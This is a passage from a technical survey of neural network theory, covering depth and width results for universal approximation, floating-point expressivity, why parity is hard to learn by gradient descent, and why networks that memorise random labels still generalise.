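*Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (Telgarsky, 2015) gives the general rule that adding two functions with k and l straight pieces produces at most k + l pieces, while composing them can produce k × l. Telgarsky applied this rule layer by layer, which also limits how many pieces networks with several layers can produce. *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) extended the argument to many other types of unit. In the version for ReLU networks that Zhao presents, the target is the tent function composed L² + 2 times, which a network can compute with on the order of L² layers and units. Every ReLU network with at most L layers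 and 2^L units has an average error of at least 1/32 on this target. According to *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026), Telgarsky's lower bound also covers certain convolutional networks and boosted decision trees, which are not neural networks.

With more than one input, the pieces are flat regions instead of line segments. According to a count by Montúfar, which Berzal restates, a single layer of 80 ReLU units with two inputs can divide the plane into at most 3,241 regions, while ten layers of eight units can produce at least 2.5 trillion. The deep network has only 680 parameters, however, so it cannot shape trillions of regions independently. Most of them are copies produced by repeated folding, like the teeth of the sawtooth, and they do not help approximate a target without such repetition. The count therefore does not establish Berzal's conclusion that depth is "fundamentally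 more powerful than width".

The advantage of depth also depends on the activation function. The wave ½ − ½·cos(1024πx) has its peaks and valleys in the same places as the ten-fold tent and never differs from it by more than 0.11. A network with one hidden layer can compute this wave with two sine units, one for the cosine and one for the constant, but it needs at least 1,023 ReLU units to approximate the wave with an error below 0.5.

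Nakhleh and Nowak (2026), in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, question whether the number of units is the right measure of a network's complexity. Modern networks often have many more parameters than training examples, so their size may reveal little about which functions training favours. Nakhleh and Nowak measure the size of the weights instead. For ReLU, their measure corresponds to multiplying the absolute weights along each path from input to output and adding up the products. Without the thresholds, the ten-layer sawtooth network above, which has only 20 units, scores 6^10, or about 60 million, while a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units scores about 2.1 million.

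They proved that for ReLU networks with one input, depth can reduce the size of the weights needed to represent a function by at most a constant factor. With several inputs, a deep ReLU network with small weights cannot oscillate rapidly along any line. They attribute the sawtooth's advantage to layers that multiply one another's scale, and hold that repeated use of the nonlinearity alone would not produce it. If training favours small weights, it disfavours a sawtooth at any depth.

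### A function that depends on distance

Eldan and Shamir (2016), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, constructed a function that needs a much wider network with one hidden layer than with two. The function depends almost entirely on the distance of the input x from the origin. A network with two hidden layers can approximate it with a width that grows only polynomially with the input dimension d. With one hidden layer, for a suitable distribution of inputs, the mean squared error stays above a fixed constant unless the width grows exponentially with d. The theorem holds for ReLU, sigmoid, step and most other common activation functions.

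With two hidden layers, the first can approximate the squares x₁², x₂² and so on, whose sum is the squared distance from the origin, and the second can apply a function of one variable to that sum. With one hidden layer, each unit varies in only one direction, so its Fourier transform lies on a single line through the origin. The target's high frequencies are spread evenly over all directions. In a high-dimensional space, each line covers so little of the sphere of directions, even when thickened, that the number of units needed to approximate the target grows exponentially with the dimension.

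Training cannot always exploit this advantage. In *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (2021), Malach, Yehudai, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir proved that gradient descent on a deep network can learn a function efficiently only if shallow networks can approximate it at least weakly, meaning somewhat better than a trivial guess. Several functions from the literature on depth separation fail this condition, so gradient training cannot efficiently find the small deep networks that represent them. Depth could still help in learning functions that shallow networks approximate roughly and deep networks approximate well.

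### The narrowest universal networks

One can also fix the width and let the depth grow. But if the first layer has fewer units than there are inputs, no depth is enough for universal approximation, whatever the activation function. The input can move in some direction v without changing any weighted sum in that layer, and later layers cannot recover the lost information. For example, the target |x|² is 0 at the origin and 1 at distance 1 along v, but the network gives the same output at both points, so it is wrong by at least ½ at one of them.

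Lu and colleagues (2017), in *The Expressive Power of Neural Networks: A View from the Width*, studied ReLU networks with d inputs and one output, using an average measure of error over the whole input space. They proved that width d + 4 is enough for universal approximation and width d is not. Width d fails because a ReLU network that narrow cannot fall to zero in every direction unless it is zero everywhere. The target functions do have to fall off, since their absolute value has a finite integral. Park, Yun, Lee and Shin (2021), in *Minimum Width for Universal Approximation*, found that the exact minimum width for d inputs and k outputs is the larger of d + 1 and k.

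The minimum width varies slightly with the region and the measure of error. Kim, Min and Park proved in 2024 that, for average error on a bounded cube, a network with d inputs and k outputs needs a width equal to the largest of d, k and 2. Their result covers ReLU and similar functions such as GELU. For worst-case error on a cube, Hanin and Sellke showed in 2017 that ReLU networks with one output need width d + 1. With ten inputs and one output, the minimum is therefore 10 for average error and 11 for worst-case error. Roughly, a network of width 10 cannot form an isolated hill. It has to connect the hill to the edge of the region by a ridge, which can be narrow enough to add almost nothing to the average error but still leaves a large error along its crest.

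These widths are small because the depth has no limit. The counting argument for the grid of pyramids still applies. A layer of 11 units that feeds another has 132 parameters, so 300 million parameters would take more than two million layers. Zhao cautions that theorems of this kind may be nonconstructive or inefficient for training.

### Activation functions that allow a fixed size

A single unit can approximate any continuous function of one variable if its activation function is specially built to contain all the approximations already. Maiorov and Pinkus (1999), in *Lower Bounds for Approximation by MLP Neural Networks*, proved a similar result for any number of inputs. Their activation function is smooth, always increasing and sigmoidal, so at a coarse scale it looks like an ordinary sigmoid. With it, a network with d inputs and two hidden layers of 3d and 6d + 3 units can approximate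 every continuous function to any tolerance. For ten inputs, the layers have 30 and 63 units. The construction relies on Kolmogorov's 1957 theorem that every continuous function of several variables can be expressed through sums and compositions of functions of one variable.

The activation function of Maiorov and Pinkus is too intricate for practical use, but Yarotsky (2021), in *Elementary Superexpressive Activations*, showed that familiar functions can replace it. A network that uses sine in some units and arcsine in others can approximate every continuous function with a fixed number of units that depends only on the number of inputs. Greater accuracy requires different weights but no more units. Yarotsky also proved that most practical activation functions lack this property. A ReLU network of fixed size, for example, has a limited number of straight pieces, so it cannot closely approximate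 functions that oscillate too many times, such as a sawtooth with enough teeth.

The digits of the weights store the information that would otherwise need more units. For example, suppose that a single sine unit, sin(wx), should be negative at x = 0.1, positive at x = 0.01 and negative at x = 0.001. The weight w = 1011π works, because sin(101.1π), sin(10.11π) and sin(1.011π) are about −0.31, 0.34 and −0.03. In this method, the last digit of the number multiplying π is always 1, and the digits before it, read from right to left, encode the signs, with 1 for negative and 0 for positive. The same method gives any pattern of signs at 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, but 1,000 points need a weight with about 1,000 digits.

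A network with a fixed number of units and a fixed number of bits per weight has only finitely many settings, so no activation function can make it universal in exact arithmetic. By the earlier count, a network with 1,000 parameters would need ten million bits per parameter to handle every pattern of pyramids on the grid with ten inputs.

### Networks in floating-point arithmetic

Computers store weights and inputs as floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of significant digits, and round the result of each operation. For L = 10, the target in Telgarsky's theorem is the sawtooth made by composing the tent 102 times. Each application of the tent removes one binary digit from the input, and a 32-bit number has only 24 significant ones. The target is therefore exactly 0 at every 32-bit number between 10^−23 and 1, because its teeth there all lie between representable numbers. A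 network that always outputs 0 would match it at all those inputs. The tent composed ten times has teeth wide enough for 32-bit numbers to resolve easily.

Small rounding errors can matter. If δ is small enough, a computer evaluates (1/δ) × (1 + δ − 1) as 0 instead of 1, because 1 + δ rounds to 1. In *Expressive Power of ReLU and Step Networks under Floating-Point Operations*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) proved that universal approximation still holds for ReLU and step networks despite such errors, apart from the unavoidable error of rounding the target itself. These networks can also store any n input-output pairs with a number of parameters proportional to n, though ReLU networks require a mild condition on the inputs. Both results need a number of parameters of the same order as in exact arithmetic.

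In *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) proved that networks can match a rounded target exactly instead of only approximating it. For ReLU, GELU, sigmoid, tanh and several other activation functions, some network reproduces the rounded version of any function at every floating-point input between −1 and 1, even if the function jumps. This is possible because the number of inputs is finite, but it is still very large. The 32-bit format has about 2.1 billion numbers between −1 and 1, so ten inputs allow about 10^93 combinations. An arbitrary function assigns an independent value to each combination, so a network that can represent all such functions needs about that many 32-bit parameters, as many as a lookup table with one entry per combination.

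Hwang and colleagues also proved that their networks pass a strict test of robustness. Interval analysis computes a range that is certain to contain a network's outputs for a given range of inputs. The computed range is usually too wide, but for these networks it runs exactly from the smallest output to the largest. On the image benchmark CIFAR-10, the best provably robust networks that they cite reach less than 63% accuracy, while ordinary ones exceed 99%. Their theorem shows that this gap is not due to a basic limit on what networks can represent, although the networks in the proof may be impractically large.

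The identity function, σ(z) = z, also works in floating-point arithmetic. It fails in exact arithmetic because it is linear, but rounding is nonlinear. Suppose a computer keeps three significant decimal digits, so numbers just above 1,000 are multiples of 10. If one layer adds 1,000 to x and the next subtracts it, the output is a step function of x. For x = 4, the sum 1,004 rounds to 1,000 and the result is 0. For x = 6, the sum 1,006 rounds to 1,010 and the result is 10.

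Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders*, modelled real hardware more closely. Graphics processors may add numbers in any order, which changes the rounding, and they compute functions such as tanh slightly inaccurately. For most practical activation functions, four layers are still enough to represent every function exactly over a wide range of inputs. The main requirement is that for any two different inputs, at least one first-layer unit gives different outputs.

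Cosine fails this requirement, although it is universal in exact arithmetic. A cosine network cannot distinguish 0 from the smallest positive number, which is about 10^−45 in the 32-bit format. A weight large enough to magnify the difference would cause an overflow at the largest inputs in the region. With smaller weights, the difference survives only near z = 0, where cosine is so flat that both results round to 1. The identity, by contrast, meets the requirement, although the theorem of 1993 rules it out in exact arithmetic. Cosine's failure would rarely matter in practice, since few applications depend on a difference of 10^−45.

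A correct output does not guarantee a useful gradient either. Park, Park and Hwang (2026), in *Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions*, studied the derivatives of a network's output with respect to its inputs, as software computes them. With ReLU, GELU, sigmoid, tanh and other common activation functions, a network can produce almost any desired outputs together with almost any desired derivatives, including derivatives that are zero everywhere. In exact arithmetic the function determines its derivatives, but in floating-point arithmetic the computed derivatives also depend on the weights and operations used. Two networks with identical outputs can therefore have completely different gradients.

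## Parity, a function easy to represent and hard to train

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. For example, 1011 has parity 1 and 1001 has parity 0. Small networks can compute parity exactly, but gradient descent usually fails to find them once the strings are moderately long. In the version researchers use to study learning, only some of the bits count, and the learner has to work out which bits those are from labelled examples.

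### Small networks for parity

A network without a hidden layer cannot compute the parity of even two bits, for the same reason that a sum of separate functions of x₁ and x₂ cannot approximate their product. One hidden layer is enough. Let s be the number of ones among three bits. Then

ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 2)

equals 0, 1, 0 and 1 for s = 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each further bit takes one more unit, with output weights that alternate between −2 and 2. The graph is a zigzag like the sawtooth in the theorems on depth, but it has only as many pieces as there are bits. Giving a bit the weight zero removes it from the sum.

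Shoshani and Shamir (2025) note in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that k + 1 ReLU units with modest weights can represent the parity of any k bits. The difficulty in training therefore doesn't come from a need for enormous weights like those in the tanh network for x².

A single unit with a cosine activation can compute the parity of any number of bits. If s is the sum of the bits, ½ − ½·cos(πs) is 0 when s is even and 1 when s is odd.

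### Why the gradient hardly depends on the target

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained a network on random n-bit strings, each labelled with the parity of a fixed, randomly chosen subset of its bits. The network had one hidden layer of 10n ReLU units, more than enough to represent any such parity. Accuracy after a given number of steps fell as n grew. At about n = 30, the network did no better than guessing after any reasonable training time.

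There are 2^n possible subsets, or about a billion for n = 30. The parities of any two different subsets agree on exactly half of all strings, because some bit is in one subset but not the other, and flipping it changes only one of the two labels. If the labels are 1 for even and −1 for odd, their average product is therefore zero, so the parities are uncorrelated.

Now let p be the network's output, h the target parity and g the derivative of p with respect to one weight. If the loss is half the mean squared error, its derivative with respect to that weight is

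E[p · g] − E[h · g],

where E is the average over all strings. Only the second term depends on the target. The 2^n parities act as perpendicular axes in the space of functions on bit strings, and E[h · g] is the component of g along one of them. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of all these components add up to E[g²]. If E[g²] is 1 and n is 30, the average squared component is about one billionth, and a typical component is about 0.00003. An average over N random examples has a sampling error of about 1/√N, so detecting the component takes about a billion examples.

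Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that the variance of the whole gradient across possible targets is at most G²/2^n, where G² bounds the average squared length of the gradient of p. The bound holds for every architecture and activation function. A wider network may have a larger G, but G would have to grow exponentially with n to offset the factor 2^n.

The argument is closely related to a limit Kearns proved in 1998 for statistical query algorithms, which receive only approximate averages over the data. As Zhao explains, such an algorithm can learn arbitrary parities only with exponentially many queries or exponentially precise answers. Gradient descent on large batches also works with approximate averages, but a gradient computed from very few examples can reveal the examples themselves. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves that stochastic gradient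 descent with small batches and carefully prepared initial weights can learn parities in polynomial time. The networks in such results, which Shoshani and Shamir call "sufficiently contrived", imitate a general-purpose computer that can then run a different algorithm.

### Learning parity by elimination

That algorithm is Gaussian elimination, the method taught in school for solving linear equations. Let vᵢ be 1 if the i-th bit counts and 0 if it doesn't. Only whether a sum is odd or even matters, so 1 + 1 = 0. The example 110 with label 1 gives the equation v₁ + v₂ = 1, 011 with label 1 gives v₂ + v₃ = 1, and 111 with label 0 gives v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = 0. Subtracting the first equation from the third gives v₃ = 1. Then v₂ = 0 and v₁ = 1, so the first and third bits count.

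For 30 bits, 40 random examples determine which bits the parity depends on with a probability above 99.9%, and a computer can calculate them in a fraction of a second. The examples therefore contain enough information, and the network in the experiment was large enough to represent the function. Since training used fresh examples at every step, the failure is an optimisation error.

Elimination needs so few examples because it considers only parities, whereas a network with 300 hidden units could fit the same 40 labels in many other ways. But a few wrong labels can spoil elimination's solution. Zhao notes that the best-known method for noisy parity, the Blum–Kalai–Wasserman algorithm, takes subexponential time, far more than elimination needs without noise. Noise therefore appears to make parity hard for every kind of algorithm, rather than only for some.

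Poor local minima do not seem to be the cause either. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies a tree-shaped model that can represent parity exactly. The paper proves that no spurious local minimum of the kind it considers blocks training, but that progress from a half-learned state can still be very difficult.

### Parities of a few bits

If only k of the n bits count and k is small, there are far fewer candidates, with 27,405 for n = 30 and k = 4. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network on such parities, with n up to 30 and k from 2 to 4. The networks included MLPs with 10 to 1,000 ReLU units, single units with a sine activation, and small transformers. With a suitable learning rate, every kind solved the problem in at least a fifth of the runs, although transformers and the narrowest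 MLPs needed batches of at least 16 examples. The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k, close to the statistical query limit.

In most runs, accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then rose suddenly. A random search would produce a similar jump, but it would sometimes succeed early, and none of a million runs did. The time to success also depended mainly on the initial weights, not on which examples came up.

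Barak and colleagues traced the success to a small difference in the gradient. The derivative for a bit's weight involves the target parity multiplied by that bit. This product is a parity of k − 1 bits if the bit is relevant, because the bit cancels out, and of k + 1 bits if it is irrelevant. An untrained unit is usually less correlated with the larger parity, so the weights of relevant bits grow slightly faster from the start, long before accuracy improves. The difference shrinks as k increases, until it is too small to use.

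### The parity of all bits

The gradient argument averages over all subsets, so it does not show that any particular parity is hard to learn. A designer who knows that all the bits count can write a program that outputs their parity without any training, yet ordinary networks fail to learn this parity too.

Shoshani and Shamir proved this for one hidden layer of ReLU units whose initial weights follow a normal distribution. For almost all such weights, the gradient is exponentially small in the number of relevant bits, and gradient descent with a little added noise moves at random. The theorem's constants mean that, with ordinary settings, it applies only when there are hundreds of relevant bits, so it does not fully explain why training already fails at about 30.

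The initial weights can determine whether a network learns parity. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues proved in *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) that a ReLU network with one hidden layer can learn the parity of all bits efficiently if each hidden weight starts at either 1 or −1, chosen at random. If the initial weights are instead drawn from a normal distribution, noisy gradient descent on the same kind of network does no better than guessing unless it takes exponentially many steps.

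The reason is visible in a single unit. If the input bits are written as 1 and −1, like the weights, each product of a weight and an input is also 1 or −1. The products sum to n − 2m, where m is the number of products equal to −1. The parity of m is either the parity of the input or its opposite, depending only on the weights. The weighted sum therefore determines the parity of the input, and training the output weights is enough to extract it.

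Abbe and colleagues also tested larger networks, with hidden layers of 512, 512 and 64 units, on 50 bits. Accuracy fell as they added more noise to the initial weights of 1 and −1. Drawing the initial weights from −2, −1, 1 and 2 instead prevented learning. The architecture and activation function stayed the same, so the differences came entirely from the initial weights.

### Periodic activation functions

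A cosine unit makes parity easy to represent, but the gradient argument still applies to it. Suppose each bit is 0 or 1 and the unit starts with the same weight w on every bit. With the best threshold, its correlation with a parity is the product of sin(w/2) for every relevant bit and cos(w/2) for every other bit. For w = 2.5 and 30 bits, the correlation with the parity of all bits is about 0.21, which is easy to detect. With the parity of 15 of the 30 bits, it is about 0.00000001. A cosine unit therefore helps if its weights start near the right values.

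*TESLA* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests an activation function made of several sines and cosines whose coefficients are learned during training. The experiment used an MLP with two hidden layers of 128 units and 100,000 examples of 32-bit parity. The new activation reached 95.9% accuracy on fresh strings, while a fixed sine reached 50.1% and common activation functions such as ReLU also stayed near chance. At 24 bits, the fixed sine reached 100%.

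Ko and colleagues set the number of frequencies to a quarter of the number of bits, based on a theoretical analysis of parity and on their experiments. On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, their activation showed no clear advantage over ordinary activations. This suggests that it succeeds on parity because it matches that particular target.

Ko and colleagues also found that accuracy stayed high up to 27 bits when they hid the relevant subset and gave 10% of the examples wrong labels. This result is harder to explain because, for an arbitrary subset, a typical gradient component at that length is below 0.0001, while the sampling error with 100,000 examples is about 0.003. The result does not contradict the gradient argument, which does not cover training in small batches that reuse the same examples, but Ko and colleagues leave the explanation of their parity results to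 future work.

### Transformers and sensitive functions

A transformer's attention can average all the bits, which gives s/n, and a ReLU network with about n units can then apply the zigzag. A single layer is not enough if the ReLU network has a fixed size. Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, proved that a transformer needs at least two layers to compute parity, and they gave a four-layer construction under more realistic assumptions. Hsu (2026), in *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity*, confirmed that the one-layer limit disappears if the network after the attention may grow with n. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) shows that one layer of attention on its own, with k heads (parallel copies of the mechanism), can compute the parity of k bits but not of k + 1.

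Transformers also have trouble learning parity, even when they can represent it. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, relate this to average sensitivity, the number of input bits that change the output when flipped individually, averaged over all strings. For n-bit inputs, it is n for parity, about √n for the majority vote, and 1 for a function that copies the first bit. Flipping one bit changes an average over n positions by only about 1/n, so the transformer has to magnify the difference with large weights or layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. This magnification also makes the output very sensitive to small changes in the weights.

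Hahn and Rofin proved that, for a sufficiently wide transformer and long enough inputs, tiny random changes to the weights ruin a solution for parity. Such solutions are isolated points that training can easily miss. In experiments with lengths from 4 to 30, the loss around solutions for parity became steeper as the length grew. For majority and first-bit functions, the loss was orders of magnitude flatter, and its steepness hardly changed with length. Some runs learned parity at length 25, and the steepness jumped just as the loss fell. The theorem describes solutions in the limit of long inputs, so it does not prove that gradient descent must fail at a given length. A recurrent network avoids the problem because it can update a single running parity at each step.

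### Training on intermediate steps

A parity of many bits breaks down into parities of two. With eight relevant bits, four pairs give four results, those four give two, and the last pair gives the answer. Each step depends on only two earlier values, so there are few candidate pairs to distinguish.

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, trained a one-layer transformer to produce these intermediate results in sequence. They proved that one gradient step is enough to learn parity if the training data include the correct result of every step and the model receives the correct earlier results as input. The number of examples needs to grow only slightly faster than n². With this training, the part of the gradient that identifies the two correct inputs is of order 1/n² instead of exponentially small. *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*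 (2024) likewise found that training on the steps takes exponentially fewer examples than training without them.

Kim and Suzuki's experiments used 64-bit strings with 8, 16 or 32 relevant bits and 100,000 examples. Models trained only on the final answer never did better than chance. Models given the correct earlier results learned parity. When a model had to continue from its own intermediate results, labels for the steps were not enough, because early mistakes carried into every later step. A filter that held back later steps until the earlier ones worked fixed this.

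These designs build in much of the answer. Labeling the steps requires knowing which bits count and how to pair them. Kim and Suzuki also fixed the function applied after attention so that it computes the parity of two bits exactly, and the model had to learn only which positions to attend to.

The steps can be removed during training. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a four-layer transformer on strings of 30 bits, 16 of them relevant, so there were about 145 million possible subsets. They began with all the steps shown and removed one level of the tree at a time. After four stages, the transformer computed the answer in a single pass with 100% accuracy. It therefore had enough capacity to compute the answer directly, and the intermediate stages made it possible to train it to do so. However, the researchers had also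 built the levels of the tree into the connections between layers.

In practice, training data may show the steps only occasionally. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on the parity of 50 bits. Some examples listed the running parity after every bit, and the rest gave only the final answer. When 75% of the examples included the steps, the model learned to write them out and was always right. When 25% did, it gave only the final answer and did no better than chance, even after about ten million examples.

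The turning point was near q = 1/3. A long answer begins with the first input bit, and half of the short answers begin with the same symbol by chance. After that symbol, continuing is therefore more likely than stopping only if q > (1 − q)/2, or q > 1/3. The model always took the more likely option, so it stopped after one symbol when q was below 1/3.

Tsilivis and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers, and accuracy quickly reached 100%. Beforehand, long answers were nearly always right and short ones were right half the time. Keeping only correct answers therefore raises the share of long ones from 25% to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.375), or 40%, above the threshold. The model had already learned the steps from the original examples, and the rewards made it use them.

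### Where the missing information can come from

Parity proves that ordinary training can fail to find a small network even when one exists. When the input bits are random and the parity is taken over an arbitrary large subset of them, averaged gradients contain almost no information about which bits count. Changing the architecture or the activation function does not alter this. Even a periodic activation function, which matches the form of parity, does not identify the relevant bits. That information has to come from elsewhere, such as initial weights that suit the target or labels for the intermediate steps.

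The distribution of the inputs can also reveal which bits matter. Barak and colleagues cite several proofs that networks can learn parities efficiently when the bits are not uniformly random. Suppose that each bit, written as 1 or −1, is 1 with probability 0.9, and that the parity depends on five bits. The covariance between each relevant bit and the parity is then about 0.15, while for irrelevant bits it is zero. A moderate number of examples is enough to distinguish the relevant bits from the rest, even if the network's design uses no knowledge of the target.

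How much the difficulty matters in practice therefore depends on the data. Hahn and Rofin expect transformers to generalise well on real data with limited sensitivity, meaning that most small changes to an input don't affect the answer.

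## Random labels and learning from finite data

Parity shows that training can fail to find a function that the network can represent. Image networks have the reverse problem, because training can fit almost any labels on a fixed set of photographs, even meaningless ones. Yet the same networks do well on new photographs when trained on correct labels.

### Photographs with random labels

The experiment that made this problem famous is by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They trained each network once on the true labels and once on a copy of the data in which they had replaced every label with a random one. The architecture, the activation function (ReLU), the size and the training settings stayed the same. These are the results without weight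 penalties or altered copies of the images:

| Network | Parameters | True labels, test accuracy | Random labels, training accuracy | Random labels, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (convolutional, small version) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (convolutional, small version) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
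| MLP, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

All four also reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels. Test accuracy with random labels was inevitably about 10%, because there was nothing to learn. But the networks fitted the random labels surprisingly easily. Training took only a small constant factor longer than on the true labels, and it also succeeded when the researchers replaced the photographs with random noise. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of random labels.

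A network's capacity is the same whichever labels it receives, so capacity alone cannot explain why a network generalises when trained on true labels but not on random ones. This undermines some standard guarantees. Rademacher complexity, for example, measures how well a family of functions can fit random labels. For these networks it is close to its maximum, so the resulting bound on test error is too weak to be useful. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) makes the same point about optimisation. Training also works on random labels, so a proof that it converges may give no information about generalisation.

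Explicit regularisation, which discourages complicated solutions, did not explain the results either. Weight penalties and random cropping raised Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 85.75% to 89.05%. On ImageNet, using all the regularisers together raised accuracy more, from 59.8% to 77.84%, but even the lower figure is far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing.

### Memorising any n points

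Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on any n distinct points in d dimensions. The units share their d input weights, so each one adds only a threshold and an output weight.

The shared weights project the points onto a line, in a direction that keeps them all apart. Suppose that three points land at 1, 2 and 3 and have the labels 1, 0 and 1. Place one threshold just before each point, at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. Each unit is then zero at all earlier points, so one can find the output weights in order:

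- At 1, only the first unit is active, with value 0.5, so its weight must be 2.
- At 2, the first unit contributes 3, so the second needs the weight −6 to cancel it.
- At 3, the first two contribute 5 − 9 = −4, so the third needs the weight 10 to bring the sum to 1.

The network fits all three labels, but at input 4 it outputs 7, which is useless as a prediction of a label that is 0 or 1.

Each CIFAR-10 image in the experiment had 2,352 input values, so a network that outputs the class as a single number from 0 to 9 can memorise all 50,000 labels with 102,352 weights. The smallest network in the table has more than ten times as many. Memorising is also a much weaker requirement than universal approximation, because it concerns a finite set of points rather than a whole region.

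### Four ways to complete a table

Fitting the examples doesn't determine a function's values on other inputs. For example, three bits give eight possible inputs, so there are 256 functions that take three bits and return 0 or 1. Suppose a learner has seen 000, 001, 010 and 011 with the label 0, and 100 and 101 with the label 1. Four functions fit these labels, one for each way of labeling 110 and 111.

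| Function is 1 when the first bit is 1 and... | Value at 110 | Value at 111 |
|---|---|---|
| (no further condition) | 1 | 1 |
| the second bit is 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the other two bits are not both 1 | 1 | 0 |
| the other two bits are not 10 | 0 | 1 |

A learner that predicts 1 for both unseen inputs gets both right for one of the four possible target functions, neither right for another, and one right for each of the other two, so it averages one out of two. The average is the same for any other prediction and any other set of six labels. No learner does better than chance on unseen inputs when its accuracy is averaged over all 256 targets, whatever its architecture, activation function or training method.

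*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves this no-free-lunch theorem for any finite number of inputs and labels, and extends it to learning from earlier problems. If every sequence of problems is equally likely, the first hundred problems give no information about the next, because guessing which problems to expect is itself a learning problem.

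The theorem still applies when the function is chosen from a small family. Their example uses arithmetic modulo 19, in which only remainders after division by 19 count. The observations are f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. The families ax + b and x³ − 4x² + ax + b each have 361 members, and one member of each fits the observations. The one from the first family is f(x) = x, which gives f(0) = 0, while the one from the second gives f(0) = 9. A small family makes a good fit by chance less likely, but these two families are the same size, so size gives no reason to prefer either.

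The theorem depends on giving all targets equal weight. Under that assumption, nearly every target looks like random labels, but the labels on photographs of cats and trucks are clearly not random. Good results on real data therefore require an inductive bias that suits the data, and researchers disagree about where in a neural network that bias comes from.

### Simple functions from random weights

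One proposal is that the bias is present before training starts. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) studied a network with seven input bits, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one output bit. There are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, functions of seven bits, and the network can represent almost all of them. The researchers drew random weights up to ten billion times and recorded which function each draw produced.

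A few functions appeared over and over, whereas hardly any would have come up twice if all functions were equally likely. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(128 · ln 2 · r), which is about 1.1% for the most common one.

The common functions were also simple. The usual definition of simplicity here is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. No algorithm can compute it in general, so Valle Pérez and colleagues measured how far a compression method could shorten the list of a function's 128 outputs. They compared the results with a general bound,

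P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where P(f) is the probability of the function f, K(f) is its approximate complexity, and a and b do not depend on f. The bound does not prove that a bias exists, since equal probabilities could satisfy it too. The evidence for the bias comes from the sampling.

Part of the reason may be that a simple function leaves many weights free. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Buzaglo and others that a disproportionately large share of a wide network's possible weight settings produce functions that a much narrower network could also compute.

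A correlation between simplicity and good generalisation could still be a coincidence. To test this, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, varied the strength of the network's bias towards simple functions. They used a network with ten layers of 40 tanh units, in which a wider spread of initial weights weakens the bias. The spread has almost no effect with ReLU units. They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. Networks with a spread of 8 generalised much worse than networks with a spread of 1 on simple targets, and both did badly on very complex ones. A learner that chose at random among all functions fitting the 64 training labels did no better than chance.

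The bias has to be very strong to have this effect, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. With a spread of 1, the probability of each function falls at about the same rate, so the two cancel and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. With a spread of 8, the simplest functions are still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but complex functions are so numerous that a random network usually computes one of them.

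These results apply to trained networks only if training picks each fitting function with roughly the same probability as random sampling would. Valle Pérez and colleagues state this as an informal assumption. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), the preprint of the later paper, Mingard, Rees and colleagues cite a comparison across many datasets and architectures in which training and random sampling gave similar probabilities to a first approximation. They found the same in their seven-bit system.

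Ordinary networks' bias towards simple functions cannot be a bias towards short programs in general. A very short program computes the parity of all the bits in a string, yet these networks fail to learn parity for long strings.

A preference for simplicity can also do harm. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that problems that have puzzled engineers for decades are unlikely to have trivial solutions, so a simple solution that appears to work is probably a shortcut. For instance, a network that recognises cows by the grass around them would pass a test on similar photographs but fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

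Mingard and colleagues claim to explain only why large networks generalise at all. They treat why one network generalises better than another as a separate question. A general simplicity bias does not explain why Inception beat the MLPs by more than 30 percentage points.

### A flexible family with a soft preference

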